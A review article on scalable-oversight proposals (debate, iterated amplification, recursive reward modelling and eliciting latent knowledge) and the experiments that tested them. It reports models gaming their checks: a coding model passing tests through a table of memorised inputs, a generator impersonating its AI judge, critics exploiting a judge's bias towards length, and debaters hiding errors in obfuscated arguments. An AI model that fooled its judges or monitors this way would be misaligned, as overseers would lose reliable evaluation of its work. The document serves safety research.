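# Alignment proposals that were rarely or never implemented: debate, iterated amplification and eliciting latent knowledge

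## What the proposals were for, and what counts as implementing one

Scalable oversight is AI alignment research on how to supervise AI systems on work their overseers cannot reliably check unaided. Between 2018 and 2021, researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and the Alignment Research Center (ARC, a nonprofit) published its best-known proposals: debate, iterated amplification, recursive reward modelling and eliciting latent knowledge. Alignment researchers have argued about them ever since, but far fewer have built them, and the companies that train the leading models have hardly used them.

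### Where human judgement runs out

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, a number that scores each output so that training can make high-scoring outputs more likely. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) sorted tasks by where the reward can come from. A program can compute it for a board game. No program can compute it for driving well, but a person can watch and judge. One person can't design a transit system or set economic policy alone, or take in enough of someone else's attempt to judge it, and waiting years for the results is too slow to learn from. They called tasks like these "beyond human scale" and knew of no general method for them.

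Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) serves the middle group. People rate a model's outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict the ratings, and training pushes the first model towards outputs with high predicted ratings. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) states an assumption behind this method, that for many tasks evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. This is often true. For example, most people could not make a simulated robot do a backflip, but they can see whether it did one (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018, *AI safety via debate*). But when an answer has a flaw too subtle for the rater to notice, RLHF rewards it as if it were sound, and training produces more answers like it.

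### One coding task, three kinds of reward

Suppose a developer asks a coding model to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a machine can run, and supplies some tests. In one such case, reported in *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 30 systems-programming tasks, the model wrote 2,900 lines of code built around a table of memorised test inputs. A table like that can pass the tests without compiling anything new.

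If the reward is for passing the tests, the fake compiler gets all of it. This kind of training is called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name that comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes how to train open language models. RLVR replaces the reward model with a program that checks the answer and gives the model a fixed reward α if the answer is verifiably correct and 0 otherwise. Reward hacking is getting high reward by exploiting errors in the reward signal instead of doing the task. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) treats it as a special case of the false positive, a wrong solution that passes the tests.

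Zhao and colleagues also measured how far test results can mislead. Their agents could see tests that checked features one at a time (for a database, each type of query command separately). A hidden set of tests combined the same features, as a real user would, and added no new requirements. The reward hacking gap is the difference between the two pass rates:

$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{hidden}}$$

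The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but the smallest gap among the worst tenth of runs rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size. The agents were revising code against tests rather than being trained on them, though the pressure is of the same kind. The measure is also broad, since it counts both outright cheating and features that merely fail to work together, which some readers would call unfinished work.

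A human rater who knew compilers would probably have caught the fake compiler by opening the file. But Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a post about their research at Google DeepMind, point out that one attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process). Nobody can read that quickly enough to supply rewards for training. Tests also do not cover everything a developer wants. For example, whether code is easy to maintain is fuzzy, meaning that no program or answer key can score it.

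The remaining option is to use a language model as the rater, which is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). An early version was Constitutional AI, which *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes as partly replacing continuous human judgement with written principles. An AI judge is cheap and can rate anything, including maintainability. But the model in training learns to exploit the judge's mistakes, which researchers call judge hacking.

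In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the paper behind the post, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics problems. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite served as a fixed judge. It voted eight times on each solution, and the share of favourable votes was the reward. The researchers knew the correct answers but did not use them in this training. Reward kept rising throughout, but accuracy rose, peaked and then fell. On a task without known answers, they would have seen only the rising reward, which would have looked like progress.

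These techniques are ordinary. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) lists supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers), RLHF and RLVR as the three optimisation methods of post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a useful one. In the recipe it presents, a reward model or an AI judge scores new outputs over many rounds.

### The four proposals

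In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed at OpenAI in 2018, two models argue about a question and a person decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. They hypothesized that refuting a lie is easier than telling one, which would let the person judge correctly on questions too hard to settle alone.

Christiano and colleagues, also at OpenAI in 2018, proposed iterated amplification, in which a person splits a hard question into easier ones and passes these to copies of the current model. The model then learns to imitate the answers that the person and the copies produce together, which makes the copies used in the next round stronger.

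Recursive reward modelling, from Leike and colleagues at DeepMind in the same year, keeps the reward model of RLHF but gives raters help from models trained earlier on narrower tasks. Someone rating a novel, for instance, might get a plot summary and a grammar check.

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report written at ARC, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how to get a model to report what it knows, including facts its overseers cannot see, such as that a thief has tampered with a security camera. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the name of this problem, and the report offers no method that they believed would solve it in every case.

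### Four levels of implementation

"Never implemented" can mean several things. Debate had running code in its first paper, and ELK had none. The levels below separate the cases.

| Level | What exists |
|---|---|
| Text only | A written description with arguments and perhaps worked examples, but nothing that runs |
| Toy demonstration | Running code on a small artificial problem, often with a program in place of the human overseer |
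| Research experiment on language models | A version that runs on language models, with measured results |
| Production use | A developer applies the scheme in training or monitoring a model that it releases |

The ELK report is text only. It uses a game played on paper, in which a "builder" proposes a way of training the model to answer honestly and a "breaker" describes a situation in which it would fail. In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, ARC said it could describe such a failure for every training strategy it had thought of, though it acknowledged that these situations might never come up in practice.

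The experiment in the original debate paper was a toy demonstration. The judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels of a handwritten digit, and the debaters chose which pixels to reveal. With six pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. The experiment involved no language and no human judge. The 2018 experiments on iterated amplification were also toy demonstrations. A hand-written program split up the questions, and Christiano and colleagues said the results gave no evidence about whether people can split up interesting real-world tasks.

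In a research experiment, Kenton and colleagues trained language models with debate by adding a critic to the RLAIF arrangement described above. The critic was a second player rewarded for persuading the judge that the solution was wrong. Peak accuracy on held-out problems was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when training on the true answers. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the latter two. The gain of about two percentage points is small, and Kenton and colleagues put more weight on accuracy staying near its peak instead of collapsing.

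Production use is the level at which "never implemented" comes closest to being true. According to Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, there is no documented case of a frontier laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production. (A company could of course use one without publishing the fact.)

The nearest thing to an exception is a tool related to ELK. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to translate a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it works, into readable text. Anthropic used the tool to audit its model Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey,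 2026) says that improving and deploying monitors that inspect activations directly has become more urgent, because of concern that models will do more of their thinking without putting it into words. The translation tool serves the purpose of ELK but does not solve the problem as ARC posed it, because its training rewards text from which a second model can reconstruct the activations but does not directly reward true text.

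A method that looks good in experiments can fail in production. Anthropic took the most effective method its automated research agents had found, tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training infrastructure, and saw no statistically significant improvement.

### Three explanations and what each predicts

One possible reason the proposals stayed so low on this scale for so long is missing code. Few outsiders will rebuild a complicated training scheme from a paper, and a reference implementation (public, working code from the method's authors) would spare them the work. If missing code was the obstacle, use should rise fairly soon after code is released. A correlation between code and use would prove little, since authors are more likely to tidy up and publish code for methods that already work. The recent growth of AI coding provides another test. Bodkin and colleagues cite reports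 from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI now writes 75% or more of their new code. If programming labour held the proposals back, that obstacle should be shrinking fast, and implementations should be multiplying.

Another possible reason the methods were rarely implemented is a lack of tasks to test them on. A useful test needs a task hard enough that the overseer needs help, and a known correct answer (ground truth) for scoring the result. Sandwiching, in which non-experts supervise a model while experts hold the answers, is one way to get both. If a lack of tasks was the obstacle, research should be concentrated on tasks with known answers.

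Kenton and colleagues chose mathematics because they could check the results, but they noted that where correct answers exist, a developer would simply train on them and would not need a judge. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, picked problems such as deception and sycophancy partly because public benchmarks measure them, and contrasted these with scalable oversight and ELK, which are hard to supervise. Machine learning researchers often favour tasks with an answer key, so the clustering of work around such tasks is only weak evidence that the availability of tasks determines which proposals get tested. A burst of work after someone released a suitable new task would be stronger evidence.

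The remaining explanation is that the methods were immature. If so, serious attempts should expose faults in the methods themselves, rather than bugs or a shortage of computing power. The 2026 debate runs at least partly fit this prediction. In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic's arguments kept getting longer, and the critic won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's bias towards length. The paper on these runs suggests that judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training unless something restricts the players.

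The theory has gaps as well. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) set out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate. They concluded that nobody could yet make a strong case, partly because nobody knows how to guarantee that a model in training is not holding back strategies that would earn it more reward. According to *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), it is unclear whether debate, amplification or recursive reward modelling works at all for fuzzy research tasks. But a fault with a workable fix counts for less than one that remains after every attempted fix. For example, a word limit was enough to keep the critic in check, though it restricted what the critic could express.

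The three explanations can all be true at once, and they can reinforce each other. Without tasks that have known answers, researchers can't easily see a method's faults, so the method stays immature. Researchers who doubt a method have little reason to publish careful code for it, and without code fewer outsiders look for tasks. The importance of each explanation can also vary by proposal. ELK had no accepted method to write code for in 2021, so a lack of code is very unlikely to have delayed it. Iterated amplification had a working algorithm in 2018, so a lack of code might have delayed that proposal.

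## Debate: the 2018 proposal, its theory and the tests with people

Debate is a game between two models, conventionally named Alice and Bob, in front of a judge who knows less than either. Irving and colleagues gave it these rules:

1. Alice and Bob both see a question.
2. Each states an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the winner.
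5. One side's win is the other side's loss (the game is zero-sum).

"AI safety via debate" proposed the game as a way to train models. A model learns through self-play, debating a copy of itself, and reinforcement learning makes the winning moves more likely. Programs have reached superhuman strength at Go and chess this way. After training, a developer can stop the game after step 2 and take the answer. People don't have to judge every training debate, because a reward model can learn to predict their verdicts, as in RLHF.

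Most early tests of debate used fixed debaters, without training them on the judge's verdicts, and measured how often the judge picked the right side. If judges can't do that, training models on their verdicts won't make the models honest, but good judging doesn't guarantee that the training will work.

If lies are easier to refute than to tell, honesty should be the winning strategy, because a liar's opponent benefits from exposing the lie. Unlike in a school debating contest, Alice and Bob are not assigned sides, so neither has to defend an answer it thinks is wrong. Exposing one false statement is also enough to win, even if the opponent made several good points.

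### How a dispute narrows to one claim

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from code review. Alice has written a code change too long for the judge to read. Bob claims one function returns the wrong value for a particular input. Alice traces the function step by step on that input and argues the value is right. Bob then picks one step, a call to an outside library, and says the library does not behave as Alice assumes. Alice cites the library's documentation, and Bob replies that the production system runs a different version from the one documented.

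At this point the judge can check which version the production system runs, without understanding the rest of the code, and the debater who was right about the version wins.

The exchange covers only one path through a huge tree of possible arguments. The judge can still learn something about the whole tree from it, because Bob chose where to attack. If the code had a worse flaw, Bob should have attacked that instead. This inference holds only if Bob is good at finding flaws.

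### The complexity argument

Irving and colleagues supported the proposal with an analogy from complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. They replaced the human judge with a fast algorithm H, where "fast" means that its running time grows as a polynomial of the question's length (like n² rather than 2ⁿ). Working alone, H can settle the problems in the class P. If one model supplies evidence x for its answer to a question q, H can settle the problems in NP, where a solution may be hard to find but is quick to check:

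$$\exists x \; H(q,x)$$

Now let Bob reply with y. Alice wins only if some statement x survives every possible reply:

$$\exists x \; \forall y \; H(q,x,y)$$

Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for all" and seems to let the same judge settle harder problems. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question and both models play optimally, the judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. With one model's help, the judge could check only NP claims. PSPACE contains NP and is probably far larger.

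Counting primes shows how this works. Suppose the question is how many primes there are below 2⁴⁰, which is about a trillion. Alice states a total and a count for the lower half of the range, and the difference is her count for the upper half. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and so on. After 40 splits, they are arguing about a single number, so the judge needs only some subtraction and one primality test, instead of about a trillion tests.

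The argument assumes that Bob knows which half is wrong. In the worst case he has to count the primes to find out, so optimal play can require unlimited computing power. The argument also assumes a reliable judge, but people tend to accept arguments for what they already believe. Alice and Bob need to be about equally strong, though self-play helps because both are the same model. Splitting also fails for simulations with random steps, because Alice could choose a run of outcomes that each look plausible but together are extremely improbable. Irving and colleagues acknowledged these limits and said that whether debate works with people is an empirical question.

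Complexity theorists proved in the early 1990s that a single untrusted prover can convince a fast verifier of anything in PSPACE, but the proof needs the whole computation in explicit mathematical form. Human judgement is a black box, which a protocol can consult but not look inside. When the computation includes human judgement, the single-prover result fails but the result for debate still holds. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, give this difference as the reason researchers turned to two provers.

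### The image experiment and its rerun

The toy demonstration in the 2018 paper used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The judge was a classifier that Irving and colleagues had trained to recognize digits from four or six randomly chosen non-zero pixels. An honest debater argued for the correct digit and a liar argued for a wrong one. Both saw the whole image and took turns revealing pixels, and the judge compared how well the revealed pixels fitted each side's digit. The liar had nine attempts, one for each wrong digit, and only the best one counted.

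| Pixels revealed | Random pixels | Debate, liar can change its answer | Debate, answers fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Most of the gain at four pixels came from making the liar commit to one wrong digit at the start. This fits the theory that a liar loses because it has to stay consistent.

The debaters were untrained search programs that had full access to the judge and tried out thousands of continuations before each move. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) mentions a follow-up by Kovařík that did use debate to train an image classifier. The bigger weakness is the baseline of random pixels, which are poor evidence. Any helper who picked informative pixels might have raised the judge's accuracy, with or without an opponent.

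A rerun in 2026 dealt with this by adding the usual baseline for debate, consultancy, in which one side argues for an answer and nobody argues against it. The judge saw four of an image's 36 squares. The consultant claimed whichever class it could best persuade the judge to accept and chose all four squares to support it. In debate, an opponent chose two of the four. The rerun used six image sets, including MNIST and sets of clothing and everyday objects.

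When the judge was trained only on random squares and the debaters searched as hard as they could, debate gave the right answer more often than consultancy on all six sets, by 4.8 to 22.9 percentage points. But averaging the judge's opinion over every possible choice of four squares did nearly as well, and debate never beat it by more than 2.9 points. The opponent seems to have helped mostly by stopping the other debater from finding rare combinations of squares that fool the judge.

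When the researchers then trained judges on the evidence each protocol produced and let them see the claimed class, debate's advantage nearly disappeared. On MNIST, consultancy scored 94.4% and the best version of debate scored 94.1%. On clothing images altered to remove the easy cues, they scored 75.5% and 76.2%, respectively.

This removes much of the support that the 2018 results gave to debate. It is weaker evidence about debates in language, because a random part of an image is usually enough to suggest the right class, while a few random lines from a book rarely answer a question about it. The judges were also small networks that could not follow an argument.

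### Debates between people

Irving and colleagues also built a website where people could debate whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog. Each debater could reveal one pixel. In informal play they found it extremely hard to lie successfully, but they left proper experiments to later work.

A group centred on New York University ran three such experiments in 2022 and 2023. All used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science fiction stories. The debaters had read the story and the judge had not, which stands in for a model that knows more than its overseer. (The group had helped to create QuALITY. A run of studies soon after a suitable task appeared fits the idea that a lack of tasks was holding debate back, but the group may well have built the task because it already wanted to study problems like this.)

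For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 experienced freelance writers to write short arguments for a right or a wrong answer and pick quotations to support them. Then 194 online workers had 90 seconds with the story to choose between the two answers. On the roughly half of questions whose wrong answer had passed both of the researchers' tests for being tempting, accuracy was 68.0% with the story alone, 73.3% with the quotations added, and 71.7% with both the quotations and the arguments added. One possible reason the arguments didn't help is that the writers worked separately and didn't respond to each other.

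The follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), therefore added rebuttals, in which professional writers attacked the earlier arguments. It kept only the better half of a pool of 32 judges and allowed five minutes per judgement. Judges were right 74.8% of the time without arguments, 72.8% with arguments, and 72.2% with both arguments and rebuttals. These differences were not statistically significant, but they give no sign of a benefit.

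*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reported a positive result. Twelve of the 19 participants came from the university's debating team. Judges saw only the debaters' arguments and the short quotations from the story that the debaters chose to reveal. They could ask questions and decide when to stop, with a small penalty for each extra round. In the consultancy condition, a single expert argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half.

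Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (p = 0.04). Debates averaged 2.7 rounds and consultancies 4.0. Dishonest consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time. In about half of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judges had failed to extract key evidence that an opposing debater would have had a strong reason to bring up.

Debater skill probably explains part of the difference from the earlier null results. When Michael and colleagues used the language model GPT-4 instead of human experts, judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy. GPT-4 was worse at finding useful quotations and rarely responded to its opponent's arguments. It was also bad at lying, which made consultancy easier to judge. If this explanation is right, debate becomes more useful as debaters get better at both arguing and deceiving, as a method meant for very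 capable models should. But the evidence for this trend is thin, because neither GPT-4 score differed significantly from the human ones.

The designs also differed in ways unrelated to skill. Parrish's judges, unlike Michael's, could search the story themselves, so the arguments had to add something to their own reading. Michael's study compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser lied half the time. Nobody tested whether good debaters would have helped Parrish's judges. Michael's team also added consultancy only partway through the study, so the two conditions had somewhat different participants. I would be wary of relying heavily on a single p-value of 0.04, and a replication would be more useful than further analysis of the same data.

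### Obfuscated arguments

The most damaging result for debate came from earlier experiments on physics questions. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates between people in which the researchers kept changing the rules to stop dishonest debaters from winning. Some debaters, for example, made vague statements and later claimed whichever meaning suited them. To counter this, the researchers added cross-examination, which lets the opponent question a copy of the debater saved at the moment of the statement. The copy has no information about the rest of the debate, so the judge can check whether its answers conflict with the debater's later story.

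They found no remedy for what they called obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that neither side could find, even though both knew the conclusion was wrong.

The standard illustration uses a very large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test proves that the number is not prime but does not reveal its factors, and finding them may be beyond both debaters. Alice nevertheless claims that the number is prime. She divides the candidate factors up to its square root into ten ranges and asserts that none of the ranges contains a factor. Bob knows that exactly one of these ten assertions is false, because the smaller factor must be in one of the ranges, but he has to guess which. Alice splits the range he chooses into ten again, and Bob guesses again. After a few rounds they are almost certainly arguing about a range with no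 factor in it, and Alice wins.

Barnes and Christiano did not think this trick would defeat debate. Bob could explain to the judge that finding factors is much harder than testing for primes, so his failure to find the flaw means little. In the physics debates it was harder to separate hard problems from easy ones in this way. Honest arguments also ran to dozens of steps, nearly all of which had to be right. To favour the honest side, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure about a single step. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is wrong, checking ten at random finds the error only 1% of the time. Otherwise the judge sees what a sound argument would look like, with one debater vouching for it and the other insisting that it has an error somewhere.

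Making such arguments takes little ingenuity. The dishonest debater picks a subclaim that would probably be true if their answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if their answer is wrong. They argue for that subclaim in the same way, one level down. After enough rounds, either they are defending something true or enough of their false assumptions have gone unnoticed that they can defend nearly anything.

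The complexity argument doesn't capture this problem because it assumes that debaters have unlimited computing power. With unlimited computing power, Bob would find the factor in the example. Barnes and Christiano concluded that with realistic debaters, a judge can essentially trust only conclusions that the debaters could verify with the computing power they have. This excludes much of what experts know, because their confidence often rests on experience they couldn't explain to a layperson step by step.

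The researchers suggested theory or experiments with models as the next steps, rather than more debates between people. This is fairly good evidence that the method was immature. The fault appeared when people seriously tried to use debate, and better code would not have fixed it.

### Doubly-efficient debate

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids obfuscation by dropping the repeated splitting. In the simplest version, Alice writes out the whole argument, Bob points to one step that he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The honest side can always win using not much more computation than it takes to solve the problem, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays constant however long the argument gets.

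Because human judgements are noisy, "Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate" also analyses a version in which debaters estimate how likely people are to agree. Suppose Alice, one of two AI debaters, is reviewing the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. She leaves out one study as badly flawed and estimates a 75% chance that a person would agree with that decision. If Bob, the other debater, disputes her estimate, the question goes to human raters. Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%.

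This version requires a limit on how much the conclusion depends on any one kind of judgement. If the probability of a "yes" shifts by at most δ on every question put to people, the probability of the final conclusion must shift by less than Kδ, for some constant K. The number of human judgements needed grows with K². For a fragile argument, K can be as large as the number of steps, in which case debate saves no human effort.

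The theorem also assumes that the debaters can predict human judgements accurately, and that someone could in principle read and check the whole argument. For Alice's code change, this would mean documenting how and why every piece works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this is often hopeless, because a computation that is short for an AI system can become far too long to write down once every step has to make sense to a person. The debaters then have to go back to splitting claims and exploring only part of the argument, which brings back the problem of obfuscation.

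### Prover-estimator debate

In their 2025 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues went back to splitting claims but changed Bob's job. Alice, the prover, still breaks a claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, now only gives a probability for each subclaim instead of having to find the false one. Alice then chooses a subclaim to pursue and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. They repeat this until they reach a claim simple enough for a human to judge. Alice is rewarded in proportion to Bob's error, but only if she got the direction right.

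In the factoring example, Bob can now say that exactly one of Alice's ten assertions is false and that each has a 10% chance of being the false one. This is consistent with his view that the number is not prime. To gain from this, Alice would have to know which of his probabilities are wrong. She doesn't know where the factor is either, so on average she gains almost nothing.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved two things about this game. An honest Bob can hold down the average reward of a dishonest Alice with computing power comparable to hers, even when she obfuscates. And an honest Alice can win against any Bob, provided that she can answer all her own subclaims and that her argument is stable. An argument is stable with parameter ρ if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of changing,

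$$P(\text{conclusion changes}) \le \rho\,\varepsilon$$

Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the claim is that most studies do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so ρ = 4 regardless of the number of studies. A chain of 100 steps that must all be right has ρ = 100. Bob can defeat a correct but unstable argument by giving low probabilities to many of its subclaims. The protocol therefore rejects some true claims instead of accepting false ones, which is the safer error.

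The guarantees could be hard to achieve in practice. The bound on Bob's computation contains a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each split. This factor is 64 for two subclaims but about a billion for ten, so Alice would have to split each claim into only two or three subclaims. The minimum reward guaranteed to an honest Alice is also small, at 1/ρ^(d+1) for an argument d levels deep. With ρ = 4 and five levels, this is about 1/4,000, which might be too weak a signal to train on. The result also concerns the game's equilibrium, which real training may not reach.

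The first version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, caused by how it defined stability. Three of the co-authors found the error and corrected it in a July 2026 revision. Buhl and colleagues had based their 2025 safety case sketch on this protocol, so part of the theory behind it was still being corrected a year later.

Chen and colleagues' paper on avoiding debate questions whether a second debater is needed. It objects that debate relies on two models of equal ability, one of which tells the truth. (Strictly, the 2018 proposal only needs honesty to be the winning strategy, but that is also unproven.) When a computation consults human judgement, a single prover can replace debate if the conclusion would stay the same with a small fraction of the human answers wrong. The verifier can then spot-check the answers. If 1% of them could be wrong without changing the conclusion, on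 the order of 100 checks are enough. Other researchers had already shown that a single prover can't replace debate for every computation of this kind.

This requirement is close to the stability condition in prover-estimator debate. Both rule out arguments that one bad step can ruin, and Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions can't be justified without such arguments.

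## Debate with language models, from prompting to training

By 2023, language models could argue well enough to replace human debaters. This made experiments easier to repeat and allowed researchers to train debaters to win, as the 2018 proposal intended. But in most studies before 2026, researchers only prompted existing models to debate, and the best early results came from tasks in which the judge could not see a text that the debaters had read.

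### Why hidden texts favoured debate

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reused the QuALITY reading questions from the studies with people. Two models that had the story argued for opposing answers before a judge that did not have it. Model judges were right 76% of the time and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% when they answered without help. Making the debaters more persuasive raised the judges' accuracy. Human judges' confidence also matched their accuracy better after debates than after consultancies.

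In this setup the judge mostly lacked facts, and a debater could supply a fact with one quotation. The judge also knew which quotations were genuine, so a dishonest debater could quote selectively but not invent evidence. An overseer of a very capable model will often lack understanding rather than facts. For example, someone may have a whole proof in front of them and still be unable to tell whether it is valid, and quoting a line from it doesn't help much. Khan and colleagues acknowledged that access to information is only one way a model can be stronger than its supervisor.

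*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) added tasks in mathematics, coding, logic and image understanding, where the judge was weaker than the debaters but saw the same material. Debate beat consultancy. It also beat a judge answering alone when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge, but without a hidden text the results were mixed.

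The gap in ability between judge and debaters also matters. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) compared debate with three other oversight games across models of different strengths. For the same gap, debate gave the overseer the best chance of success, but in every game that chance fell as the overseen model got stronger.

Early attempts to train debaters also used QuALITY. In a 2023 progress update, Anthropic reported finding no significant gain in judge accuracy from training. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) reported the first such gain in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They trained a judge to give calibrated probabilities, then trained the debaters with a variant of direct preference optimization, a method that makes the preferred output in each pair more likely. But it is unclear whether the gain came from having an opponent.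 In preliminary experiments by NYU's Alignment Research Group, judge accuracy rose with the debaters' skill both in debate and in baselines that lacked its distinctive features, so a judge may simply do better with a more skilful helper.

Both training projects also assigned debaters the wrong answer half the time, while the 2018 rules let each debater choose its answer. Half of the training rewarded skill at defending a falsehood, and the models never had to produce an answer of their own. Ranaldi and Ranaldi (2026), in *Agentic Oversight via Dialectic Reasoning*, avoided this by letting models argue only for answers that matched their beliefs. They then fine-tuned the debaters on a weaker judge's verdicts and found that this improved the debaters' reasoning.

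### Training against a frozen judge

The Google DeepMind experiments that Kenton and colleagues published in August 2026 are much closer to how a developer might use debate. A generator solves a competition mathematics problem, a critic argues that the solution is wrong, and a weaker judge decides whether the final answer is correct. One model plays both the generator and the critic, with a different prompt for each role. Each player reasons privately before writing the text that the judge and the other player see. The judge's weights stay frozen.

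The generator's reward is the share of the judge's eight votes that favour it, and the critic's reward is the remaining share. If six votes favour the generator, it receives 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25. Roughly half of each training batch updates the model as generator, and the rest updates it as critic.

Because a developer would keep only the generator's first answer, Kenton and colleagues do not require the critic to be honest. They compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues as forcefully as possible whether or not the client is guilty. They accept lies from the critic if the generator ends up giving better answers.

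The judge model solved 66.7% of the held-out problems by itself. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it. This setup imitates a developer using last year's model to help train its successor by supervising it, which Kenton and colleagues expect to become normal practice.

To see whether the judge was being fooled, they compared its verdicts with the true answers using the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

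$$\text{MCC} = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(a+c)(b+d)(c+d)}}$$

Here a is the number of right answers the judge accepted, b the number of wrong answers it accepted, c the number of right answers it rejected, and d the number of wrong answers it rejected. A perfect judge scores 1 and a judge that guesses scores about 0. The MCC is more informative than accuracy here because a judge that accepts everything looks accurate once most of the solutions are right. Kenton and colleagues used a falling MCC as their measure of reward hacking.

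The MCC fell steadily in the RLAIF baseline, which had no critic, while the reward rose, but it stayed stable for much longer with a critic. This stability is more useful than debate's gain of about two percentage points in peak accuracy, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

The gain in peak accuracy is also based on only three baseline runs, one RLVR run and four debate runs, and the debate runs differed in their word limits or prompts. Kenton and colleagues calculated a 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak, but they consider this figure overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent evidence. They also cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate to keep two-player training stable. A model that learns more slowly may take longer to find a judge's weaknesses, so part of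 the stability could come from the lower learning rate rather than the critic.

### How the generator fooled the judge

The baseline generator's main trick was to impersonate the judge in commentary it added to its solutions. In a variant with a weaker judge, for example, it wrote "The judge is convinced". Impersonation appeared in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all by 60%. The generator also adopted an authoritative tone and sometimes declared that the problem was flawed. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

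The impersonation did not develop when the game included a critic. The generator still took mathematical shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed, but the judge kept working through solutions step by step. Kenton and colleagues do not know exactly why the critic had this effect.

A trick like impersonation probably spreads so easily because it works on every problem, while a mathematical technique works only on some. Consistent with this, the reward the generator earned from the judge carried over well to new problems, whereas the reward from RLVR carried over much less, and training on only a fifth of the problems widened this difference. A small number of hackable problems could therefore teach a model to fool its judge on many others.

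Kenton and colleagues also tried to protect the judge without a critic. When they asked the judge to choose the better of two solutions, the generator hacked it faster, because the judge often preferred a solution for reasons other than correctness. Making the generator write short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy, and its performance then fell faster than in the baseline.

Prompting the generator to give wrong answers had little effect on its peak accuracy. It followed the instruction at first, and once wrote "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer" in its solution, but it learned to ignore the instruction during training. This is a mild test, as Kenton and colleagues note, because an instruction in a prompt is much easier to train away than a tendency the model has already learned.

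They also don't claim that debate would be safe between models that already have the goal of deceiving their overseers, because two such models could cooperate to fool the judge. The plan is to start from a model that doesn't tend to collude and use a reward that sets its two roles against each other.

### How critics hack the judge

The critic also learned to fool the judge. Its useful strategy was to point out skipped steps and unjustified claims, but it also quibbled about wording, such as by asking whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. According to Kenton and colleagues, critiques used a lot of bold type and capital letters and demanded that the judge reject a solution because of its "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw". Some runs used a prompt instructing the critic to act as an honest broker and confirm correct solutions. Early in training it often did, but by the end it rarely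 conceded anything and behaved the same as a critic prompted to attack.

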